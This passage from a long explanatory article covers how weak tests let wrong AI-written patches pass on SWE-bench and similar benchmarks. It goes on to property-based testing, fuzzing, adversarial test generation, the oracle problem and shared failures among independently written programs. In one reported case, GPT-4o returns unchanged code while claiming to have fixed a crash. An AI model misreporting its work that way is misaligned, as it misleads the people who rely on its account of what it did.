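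SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, on which the best system solved 45.9% of the tasks, but its tests are no stronger. The same method exposed wrong patches on 97 of 150 sampled tasks (65%) and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The 65% is not directly comparable to the 50% for SWE-bench Verified, because the Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one system had passed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that systems had solved 81.6% of the Verified tasks as of late 2024. If that share still held, the 251 Verified tasks with weak tests would be about 62% of the solved ones, close to the figure for Pro.

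New tests based on one human fix can wrongly reject other valid fixes. SWE-ABS guards against this in two ways. After writing the first tests, the model looks for ones that depend on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. In the second stage, some patches meant to be wrong turn out to behave exactly like the human fix. If one of these fails a test, the test must be too strict, and the model rewrites it.

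These safeguards missed some cases. When Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found overly strict tests in 53. One issue was about pytest, a testing tool, crashing when it printed certain data. The human fix happened to shorten the printed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, although it wasn't in the issue. The team corrected the tests for these 53 tasks by hand and used the corrected tests to get the figure of 2,184. Leaving those tasks out gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Nobody outside the team has measured how many valid patches the final tests still reject, and the classification of the 100 patches had no category for patches that were correct after all.

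### Why the estimates differ

All these audits concern SWE-bench Verified, but their results range from 1% to 20%:

| Method | Patches tested | Share wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 from three tools | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual inspection | the same 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| UTBoost's new tests | 584, all on 26 weak tasks | 15.7% |
| UTBoost's new tests, rerun for comparison | 11,041 from 30 systems | 1.0% |
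| SWE-ABS without the 53 corrected tasks | 11,041 from 30 systems | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 systems | 19.8% |

Much of the difference between the two UTBoost figures comes from what each total includes. The 15.7% covers only patches for tasks that Yu, Zhu and colleagues already knew had weak tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on every accepted patch in their own collection, 105 patches failed, on 10 tasks instead of 26. They do not explain why fewer tasks were affected, but newer systems may have stopped making some of the older mistakes.

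The patches are the same, so the gap between 1.0% and 19.8% comes from the tests. UTBoost uses a model to choose where to add tests, while SWE-ABS also writes tests to catch specific wrong patches. SWE-ABS used a stronger model too, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from its method.

The estimate of 11.0% is lower than the SWE-ABS figure partly because Wang, Pradel and Liu leave out cases they could not decide. SWE-ABS has no undecided category and counts a patch as wrong if it fails any of the final tests, so some of its rejections probably involve behaviour that the issue left open. The two studies also used different patches. The three tools that Wang, Pradel and Liu tested scored between 53% and 62%, while the top 30 systems at the end of 2025 all scored above 70%. A system that solves more tasks may be solving ones with weaker tests, though neither study examined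 this. Between a tenth and a fifth of the accepted patches were probably wrong, depending on how one interprets unclear issues.

### When a change comes without a test

SWE-bench requires at least one test that fails before the fix. Many changes to real software come with no new test, so passing the existing tests shows only that the old features still work. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. They asked three models to reproduce each change from its original description, in one attempt and without feedback. Two of the researchers then compared every result with the human version and traced how it handled the relevant inputs.

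GPT-4o did best of the three. Test suites could run on 143 of its 212 patches, and 124 of those, or 87%, passed. The manual inspection found only 69 of the 212 correct. For FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, all 56 patches that could be tested passed, but only 10 of the 75 patches were correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. Adding up the same minimum for each project shows that at least 56% of GPT-4o's passing patches were wrong.

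Some of these patches changed nothing. One task described a crash when a lookup table already contained an empty key. GPT-4o returned the original code and said it had fixed the problem. An unchanged program passes the tests it passed before. Newer models would surely do better than GPT-4o, but a suite with no test for the requested change would accept an empty patch from any of them.

### Tests that reject correct code

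Test suites also reject correct programs. TACO's tests rejected a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs, twice the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. One likely cause is that some problems have several right answers. He, Choi and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset need a special function to compare outputs, for example because the order of the items does not matter. A plain text comparison would reject a correct answer in a different order. HardTests includes such functions, and accepts an expected output only if two human-written solutions agree on it. Its tests still rejected 4% to 8% of the models' correct programs.

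In real projects, the tests may require something that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's 93 developers looked for this fault, among others, but did not remove every case. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a misleading error message in astropy, an astronomy library. The project's test requires the new message word for word, so a patch with an equally clear message in different words would fail.

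The human solution can depart from the specification. One change that Chong, Ahmed and colleagues studied adds a function whose description requires it to return 0 if its input has the wrong type, but the human version returns −1. All three models followed the description, although their code failed to compile for other reasons. A test that took its expected output from the human version would fail a program for following the description, and in a repair loop it would lead the model to replace correct behaviour with incorrect behaviour.

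The audits of SWE-bench Verified examined only patches that had already passed, so they could lower the scores but not raise them. The leading system's 62.2% doesn't count any correct patches that the original tests rejected. The audits don't show how many there were, and finding out would require examining the failed patches too.

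## Searching for an input that breaks the program

The audits caught wrong programs by running them against stronger tests. Someone debugging a new program doesn't have those tests yet and has to search for an input that makes it fail. This requires a source of valid inputs and a way to recognize a failure. Sometimes a crash is enough, but otherwise the tester needs the correct answer, or at least a property that the correct answer must have.

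### Boundary values

In boundary-value testing, the tester tries values at each limit in the specification and just either side of it, because programmers and models often write `>` where they need `>=` or stop a loop one step early. More than half of the wrong programs that Bansal and colleagues classified had a wrong condition or an off-by-one error. For the shop discount, the tester would try orders of 9, 10 and 11 items, and the order of 10 exposes the bug.

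In the stretch problem, the list can be empty, k can be 0, and a sum can equal k exactly. That suggests testing an empty list, [0] with k = 0, and [3] and [4] with k = 3. The sliding-window program gets all of these right. Whole numbers can also be negative, so a careful tester might try [−5, −3] with k = 0, for which the program correctly returns 2. The program fails only if earlier numbers push the sum above k and a later negative number brings it back down. Testing each limit separately is unlikely to produce that combination.

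### Random inputs and fuzzing

Random testing runs the target on thousands of inputs produced by a small program called a generator. It can only find failures on inputs the generator can produce. Suppose the generator draws lists of positive numbers, like those in the three visible tests. Once the sum of a stretch exceeds k, extending the stretch can only raise the sum, so the sliding window can safely drop numbers from the left. The program is correct on every such list, and a million random tests would all pass. If the generator instead draws lists of two numbers uniformly from −1000 to 1000 and sets k to 0, about one list in eight exposes the bug.

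A generator may also almost never produce the kind of input that breaks the program, even if it can produce every permitted input, as with the random trees that were hardly ever long chains.

A typical fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones and keeps those that run new parts of the code. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they need no expected outputs. The sliding-window program never crashes on a permitted input, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would report nothing.

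### Property-based testing

A property is a statement that must hold for every permitted input. A property-based test draws inputs from a generator and checks the property on each one. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a sorting function, whose output must be in order. A function that loses half the list can still pass that test, so a better test also checks that the output contains the same items as the input.

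The stretch problem has a convenient property: reversing the list should not change the answer. With Hypothesis, the main Python library for such tests, the check takes three lines:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_reversal(nums, k):
    assert longest_stretch(nums, k) == longest_stretch(nums[::-1], k)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis draw any list of integers and any k of at least 0. By default it tries 100 inputs. With k = 0, the sliding window returns 1 for [1, −1] and 2 for [−1, 1]. At least one of these results must be wrong, and the test shows this without anyone working out the correct answer.

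Some properties are much better than others at exposing a given bug. Adding a number to the end of a list can never shorten the longest stretch, but the faulty program satisfies this property because its variable `best` never decreases. The reversal test can also miss the bug. On [1, −2, 1] with k = 0, the program returns 2 instead of 3, but the test passes because the list is the same in both directions.

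Random failing inputs are often long and hard to understand. Property-based testing libraries therefore shrink them: they try simpler versions and keep any that still fail. Here is one possible sequence for the stretch problem:

1. The generator finds that [4, 9, −7, 1] with k = 3 fails.
2. Removing the 4 and the 1 leaves [9, −7], which still fails.
3. Lowering the 9 to 4 gives [4, −7]. Any lower positive number would no longer exceed k, and the failure would disappear.
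4. Lowering k to 0 still gives a failure, and the 4 can then drop to 1.
5. Replacing −7 with −1 gives [1, −1] with k = 0.

The order of the steps affects the result, so the shrunken input is small but not always the smallest possible. If a simple shrinker replaced −7 with −1 before lowering k, it would get stuck at [4, −1] with k = 3, because simplifying any single value further would make the failure disappear.

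### Trying every small input

Another approach is to try every input up to a certain size. There are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 lists of up to four numbers from −2 to 2. Combining each with k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 2,343 cases, which a computer can run in well under a second. A slow program that checks every stretch can supply the answers:

```python
def slow_stretch(nums, k):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
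        for j in range(i, len(nums)):
            if sum(nums[i:j+1]) <= k:
                best = max(best, j - i + 1)
    return best
```

The two programs disagree on [1, −1] with k = 0, for instance. The sliding window returns 1, but the answer is 2 because the whole list adds up to 0. Five of the 75 cases with exactly two numbers already fail, so the search did not need lists of four.

This method only finds faults that show up on at least one small input. Many logic errors do, but excessive running time, a common fault in the HardTests experiments, does not show up on a list of four numbers. The number of cases also grows quickly with the length of the list, reaching about 1.5 million for lists of up to eight numbers.

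### Comparing two programs

Running the slow program next to the fast one is an example of differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs meant to do the same job. They might be old and new versions of the same code, or two separate attempts by a model. If their outputs differ on a permitted input with only one right answer, at least one program is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

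Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programs may contain the same mistake. The candidate programs in *AdverMCTS* can also share a mistake. If asked for a second solution to the stretch problem, most models would probably write another sliding window, and both programs would give the same wrong answer on [1, −1]. The slow program is better for comparison because it uses a different method and is simple enough to check by eye.

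### Agents that test real libraries

Thinking of useful properties is the hardest part of property-based testing, and language models can now do much of it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that instructs a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, to test a module. The agent reads the module's code and documentation, proposes properties that the code is supposed to have, and writes Hypothesis tests for them. It then runs the tests and examines each failure, revising the test if the failure looks like a false alarm and writing a bug report otherwise.

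Researchers ran a bug-finding agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports chosen at random from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. With a stricter ranking, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid. One report concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library, whose function for drawing from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although that distribution contains only positive values. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

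Each report cost $5.56 on average, or about $10 per valid bug by Maaz and colleagues' estimate. That estimate applies the 56% validity rate to all the reports, including the lowest-ranked fifth, so the true cost per valid bug was probably somewhat higher.

Some false alarms came from testing reasonable properties that the software did not guarantee. For example, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The function returned other days for some years under the Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended.

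Naziri and colleagues gave this agent ten much larger programs, including PostgreSQL (a database), GCC and Clang (compilers) and PyTorch (a machine-learning library). Many of these take input written in a particular language, so a generator has to write valid database queries or C programs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had made after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three and not yet responded to the rest.

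The study also compared the agent with specialized fuzzers. In 12 hours, the agent's tests covered 73% to 85% as much of the compilers' and PostgreSQL's code as the leading fuzzer did. The compiler fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC found 4, and the agent found 4, with no overlap. But most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a tool that only looks for crashes cannot detect. Naziri and colleagues suggest giving the fuzzers properties that a model has extracted from the documentation.

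The agent had more difficulty when a program's relevant behaviour was not visible. Cronie, which runs scheduled jobs, does not report how it has interpreted a line of its schedule, so one test could check this only by making the schedule exceed one of cronie's limits.

A good generator is useful even when tests check few properties. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) describes a package of generators for Awkward Array, a Python library for irregularly shaped data. Tests using these generators covered fewer than 20 functions, with one or two properties each, and found more than 30 bugs in the library and one in Hypothesis.

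### Writing inputs from the specification alone

A person or model trying to break a program can work from the specification alone or also read the program. Inputs based only on the specification can be reused to test every program written for the same task.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of attack. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, with 200 wrong human submissions for each. In the first task, a model sees only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs, and its score is the share of wrong submissions that fail on at least one input. The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, exposed 95.7% of the wrong submissions with 20 inputs, close to the 97.2% that two human experts achieved on a sample of 20 problems.

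High scores like this can be misleading, because many wrong submissions make the same easily caught mistakes. Luo and colleagues designed their benchmark, TC-Bench, to avoid this. They discarded wrong programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. For each problem, they then chose a set of the remaining programs whose failed tests overlapped as little as possible. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started with. On 100 problems, one test-writing method caught nearly all the wrong programs in the unfiltered collection but only a little over half of the selected ones.

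The best result on the full benchmark was 63%, from Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method. That method and the runner-up both ran a correct program to get the expected outputs. The best result without a correct program was 36%. The method mattered more than the model. With the method from LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught 58% of the wrong programs and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 caught 59%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught only 19% when it wrote inputs and outputs directly.

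These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably much better. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems, with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. A test gets credit for a bug if it fails on the buggy library and passes once that bug alone is fixed. Agents may read both the documentation and the code. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), two testing agents based on Claude Opus 5 found 85% and 88% of the benchmark's bugs.

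### Reading the program to find its fault

Someone reading the sliding-window program can look for a breaking input by working out when dropping a number from the left would be a mistake. It is a mistake if a later number would have brought the sum back within the limit. Only a negative number can do that, which suggests an input such as [1, −1] with k = 0.

During a Codeforces contest, participants can "hack" another participant's submission that has passed the preliminary tests by supplying an input on which it fails. They gain points if the hack succeeds and lose points if it doesn't. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of about a million attempts, of which roughly 40% succeeded and another 15% used an input that broke the problem's rules. Most of the successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the rest made it exceed its time limit.

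The published dataset contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. It leaves out about 105,000 others because Codeforces shortens long inputs in its records. Hacks that make a program exceed the time limit usually need very long inputs, so the dataset probably underrepresents them. Hort and Moonen could match the hacks to the source code of only 2,196 submissions, so for most hacks the dataset has the input but not the program it broke.

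The second task in TestCase-Eval is modelled on hacking. The model sees the problem and one wrong program, and writes a single input to break it. The table compares the results with those for a single input written from the problem alone.

| | Problem only | Problem and wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 36.5% |

The two tasks use different samples of wrong programs, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but seeing the program seems to have helped the human experts a great deal and not to have helped these early-2025 models. The models were especially poor at exposing slow programs. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 21% of those, compared with 52% of programs that gave wrong answers.

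*CodeHacker* describes an agent that does better by running code as well as reading it. The agent first tests its own validator by writing forbidden inputs that the validator might accept and unusual but permitted inputs that it might reject, then corrects any mistakes. Human experts had to help with fewer than 5% of the problems.

The agent then studies the target. If it suspects that a program fails on graphs with disconnected parts, for example, it runs the program on two isolated points. It can also calculate how many steps the program would take on the largest permitted input. Finally, it creates attacks in three ways:

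- A stress test makes very large or oddly shaped inputs.
- A model writes inputs aimed at the suspected fault.
- A specialized tool attacks programs that compare pieces of text by their hashes, which are short numbers calculated from the text. It constructs two different texts with the same hash, so the program treats them as equal.

For large inputs, the model writes a program that generates the data, because it could not write out 100,000 numbers reliably itself.

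The targets were contest submissions that had passed one set of tests but failed the official ones. The agent broke 65% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model and 51% with GPT-5-Mini. When DeepSeek V3.2 did not reason before answering, the success rate fell to 24%. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the step that analyses the code lowered success by only 1.5 points, while removing the chance to revise a rejected attack lowered it by almost 5. The hash attack applied to only about 0.4% of submissions but broke all of those, which random testing would have been very unlikely to do.

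Reading the code can also mislead an attacker. If the code applies a wrong rule consistently, a model may think the rule is intended and write tests that agree with it. Shukla and colleagues therefore had their agent read the specification and write down what must always be true before it opened the code to look for inputs that might break those rules. They tested it on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements, and compared it with a version of Maaz and colleagues' agent that saw only the code.

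The two agents found 169 distinct bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, the specification-first agent alone found 56, and the code-only agent alone found 43. The specification-first agent needed 566 tests, and the code-only agent needed 1,384. Of the bugs that only the specification-first agent found, 61% involved wrong calculations or wrong changes of state, such as an order moving to a stage it should not reach. That share was 31% for the code-only agent, and about half of the bugs it alone found were failures to handle malformed or extreme inputs.

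A separate agent decided which failures were real bugs, but it ran on Claude Opus 5, the same model as the two testing agents. People checked only 25 of the bugs, so the totals are approximate. The two testing agents also had different prompts, which may account for some of the difference between their results. In an earlier experiment with closely matched prompts, rules taken only from the specification exposed fewer bugs than rules taken only from the code, though the two sets of bugs were again quite different. Using both kinds of attacker therefore seems best.

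### Setting models against each other

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdverTest, which improves tests by repeatedly looking for faults they don't catch. It uses two model-based agents and no training. One agent writes tests for a Java method. The other plants faults, each a change to a single line, where the tests seem weak. The first agent then sees the faults the tests missed and writes tests to catch them, and the cycle repeats.

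With DeepSeek V3.2, the full loop of test writing and feedback on missed faults found 66.6% of 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in open-source Java projects. The best earlier model-based tool found 61.4%, and EvoSuite, which searches for tests without a language model, found 40.8%. On a smaller set of bugs, and with a weaker model, the full loop found 54% and a single round of test writing found 27%. Telling the test writer that some faults had escaped, but not which ones, gave 40%. Chang and colleagues count a bug as found if any test fails on the buggy version, without requiring that test to pass on the fixed version, so some of the successes may be tests with wrong expected outputs.

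The same kind of contest can train a model. *ATGen* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The model sees a problem and a wrong program, and writes one input with its expected output. It earns reward for each of these:

- The expected output matches that of a known correct program.
- The wrong program fails the test, which counts only if the expected output is right.
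- The answer follows the required format.

As the tester improves, the original wrong programs become too easy to break. Another model then writes new solutions to the same problem, and the system picks one that is wrong but passes the current test. These programs contain natural mistakes, whereas training on faults planted on request might teach the tester to spot only artificial ones.

On 911 wrong programs, the trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct and successful test 37.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo and 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier trained test writer. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of wrong programs already reached 34.0%, so it accounted for most of the gain. On the hardest third of the programs, the full method scored 21.1%, barely ahead of GPT-4-turbo's 20.1%.

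*ATGen* also reports a trade-off between finding a damaging input and knowing the right answer to it. This table shows what happened when the training (here without the fresh wrong programs) rewarded different things:

| Reward for | Expected output right | Input breaks the program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, plus damaging inputs even if the output is wrong | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
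| Only tests that meet both conditions | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three kinds of success | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

The model could learn to break 63% of the programs, but it tended to do so with unusual inputs whose correct outputs were hard to predict. The share of usable tests stayed at about 30% regardless of the reward. If the correct outputs came from another source, the first reward would clearly be the best.

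*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests, using a method called Test Cases Scaling. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if its expected output matches the output of a known solution and it does not copy an example from the problem. In the second stage, the test must also make a wrong program fail. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so they change as the model improves.

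Training begins with the easier goal because a weak model almost never meets both conditions by chance. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, their smaller model received almost no reward for a long time and so had little to learn from. They instead switched to the second reward once about 75% of the model's tests had correct outputs, which took 200 training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

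After training, the system generates several programs for a problem and writes one test for each. It runs every program on all the tests and chooses the one that passes most. For the larger model on LiveCodeBench, the results were:

| | One attempt | Best of 32, own tests | Best of 32, own and public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| After training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

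Before training, using only the public tests that came with each problem gave 46.0%, so adding the model's tests hardly helped. Training also made the model better at writing code, which accounts for part of the gain in the other columns.

Xu and colleagues explain the gain from better tests with a formula. Let α be the probability that a test has a wrong expected output, and δ the probability that a test catches a given wrong program while a correct one passes. For N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

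(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2).

The first stage of training is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ. Both matter in the formula, but it guarantees little at the scale of the experiment. With 32 programs and 32 tests, the limit is below 100% only if δ exceeds α by more than about 0.46. If the difference were 0.3, bringing the limit down to 5% would take about 143 tests.

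## Deciding what the correct output is

An unusual input is useless for repair until someone knows what the program should have returned. A person can see that the answer for [1, −1] with k = 0 is 2, but can't work out the answer by eye for a list of 10,000 random numbers. Testers call the difficulty of determining the correct output the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

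An oracle that accepts a wrong output leaves the bug in the program, and rejecting a correct output may lead the model to break correct code.

The line `assert longest_stretch([1, -1], 0) == 2` looks the same whether the 2 came from the specification, another program or a model's guess. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as oracles. They recommend asking what one could point to in defending a verdict. In 35 studies, this was a written description of what the program should do. In 17 it was the code itself or its existing tests, and in another 17 only the model's own knowledge. The other 14 relied on a person, a second program or an earlier version.

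### People, slow programs and properties

A person who knows what the program is for can usually decide what the correct output is, but only for a few small inputs, so it helps to shrink a failing input before showing it to anyone. People also disagree about the right result. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) suggests that, for practical purposes, the author of a change should decide. If the specification leaves a case open, as many of the SWE-bench issues did, someone has to decide the correct output before any oracle can check for it.

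A slow but straightforward program can supply many more answers. The program `slow_stretch` adds up every stretch separately, which takes about n³/6 additions for a list of n numbers. That is a manageable 167 million for 1,000 numbers, but about 167 trillion for 100,000, which would take nearly two days at a billion additions a second. Detecting a fault that appears only on large inputs therefore requires a different oracle. The slow program can also be wrong if its author misread the specification.

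Tests can check a property, such as the rule that reversing the list must not change the answer, on inputs of any size. But a violation doesn't show what the right answer is or, in the reversal test, which of the two results is wrong. The model can still use the violation as feedback, provided that the specification guarantees the property.

### Existing programs

Sometimes a trusted program already does the same job, and its output can be compared with that of the program under test. For features that should not change, the trusted program can be an earlier version of the program under test, although the comparison can't reveal a fault that the earlier version already contained.

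In early 2026, Anthropic used an existing program to debug a new compiler, which translates programs in the language C into machine code. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write the compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

At first, each agent could pick a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. This stopped working when they began compiling the Linux kernel. That was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

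Carlini solved this by using GCC, a well-established C compiler, as the oracle. The test was whether the compiled kernel worked, because GCC and the new compiler could translate the same program into different machine code and both be correct. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If it broke, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. This let each agent work on bugs in different files. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

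The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one start-up step on x86 processors, and new features frequently broke existing ones. A working kernel is also an incomplete check, since errors could remain in code that the kernel rarely runs. The method was possible because C compilers already existed, but someone asking for a new kind of program usually has nothing to compare it with.

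### The program under test

The easiest way to get an expected output is to run the program and write down what it returns. For the sliding window, this gives:

```python
assert longest_stretch([1, -1], 0) == 1
```

This test records the bug as correct behaviour. It passes, adds to coverage, and fails only when someone fixes the bug. Such tests, which older test-writing tools such as EvoSuite produce by design, are useful for detecting later changes but can't find a bug that is already there.

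A language model can make the same mistake if it reads the code before writing the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered their fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%. One remedy is to produce the input and the expected output separately. In the experiments for *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers took inputs that exposed a fault and asked a model to fill in the expected outputs from the task's written description.

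### A model's judgement

Working from the description avoids copying the program's bug, but the model may still get the answer wrong. The evidence on how often this happens in real software is thin. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested five models on ten real bugs from a Java library. The researchers wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, and the models wrote oracles from the requirements without seeing the code or any examples. Their verdicts agreed more with the requirements than with what the program did. However, the researchers based each requirement on the developers' fix for the bug, so it described exactly the behaviour in question, which ordinary specifications rarely do.

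Models can also make mistakes in the calculation itself, as the small model trained in *ATGen* often did. A model can avoid these mistakes by writing and running a second program to calculate the output, but that program may be based on the same misunderstanding as the first.

### Agreement among independent programs

A common method is to run several programs on the same input and take the most frequent output as correct. On [1, −1], two sliding-window programs and one slow program would return 1, 1 and 2, so the vote would select 1, which is wrong. For this reason, *AdverMCTS* has a model judge the disagreement instead of counting votes.

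Engineers proposed a similar method for safety-critical software decades ago. They would write two versions of a program, run both on a huge number of inputs, and assume the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. This method assumes that programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

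Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

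Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Every output was true or false, so any two programs that got the same output wrong also agreed with each other.

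About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

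The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that half of all programs fail on each of the others. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 40,000, but they actually do so on one in 400.

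Using more programs does not necessarily help on difficult inputs. If 60% of all programs would make the same mistake on some input, a majority vote among three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which better training and more stable specifications greatly reduced the number of shared failures.

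### Shared mistakes in model-written programs

Two models can misread a specification in the same way. Suppose both overlook the word "unbroken" in the stretch problem and pick numbers from anywhere in the list. One writes a program that sorts the list and adds the smallest numbers first, and the other writes a slower program that tries every selection. Both programs pass all three visible tests, but on [1, 5, 1] with k = 2 they return 2 instead of 1. Comparing the fast program with the slow one does not expose the mistake, because both are based on the same misreading.

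*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding tools and 23 models, which wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.

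The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the triangle they form has an angle of more than 90 degrees, a smaller circle contains them, so these programs could conclude that the points did not fit when they did. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several of the coding tools.

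Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the worst failed on 419 inputs.

Shared mistakes also limited voting in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority of five was correct 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, it was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

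Shared failures exceeded chance by more on corner cases than on ordinary inputs. The corner-case suites were about twice as large, which alone makes the excess look bigger, so the true difference may be small. But a search for failing inputs concentrates on corner cases, so agreement on those inputs is less trustworthy than agreement on random inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Failures on different inputs may therefore come from the same misunderstanding of the problem.

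Agreement between different models is still somewhat useful. Almeida and colleagues found that pairs of model-written programs could be more reliable than single ones, especially when the two came from different sources. They counted a pair as successful if either program was right. This measure suits a search for bugs, where a disagreement is enough to justify a closer look, but it does not show which output to trust.

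### Ruling out forbidden inputs

Even a correct oracle can't help if the input violates the specification. For example, the sliding-window program crashes on the list [1] with k = −1 because it keeps dropping numbers after the window is empty. The specification doesn't allow this input, so a repair loop that treated the crash as a bug would waste effort.

A validator for the stretch problem only has to check that the list contains whole numbers and that k is not negative. Other problems need more complicated validators, such as one that searches each network for loops when the problem rules them out. A validator can hide real bugs if it is too strict and rejects valid inputs, or cause false bug reports if it is too lenient and accepts invalid ones.

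### The AtCoder audit

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, combined several kinds of oracle to check programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. They chose 106 problems with only one right output for each input, and took up to 200 accepted C++ submissions per problem, for a total of 20,375. Human programmers had written all of them. The audit worked as follows:

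1. A coding agent read the problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs designed to expose mistakes. It could not see AtCoder's tests or the submissions under audit.
2. Eight accepted solutions, including the one the agent had seen, ran on each input. The majority output became the expected output.
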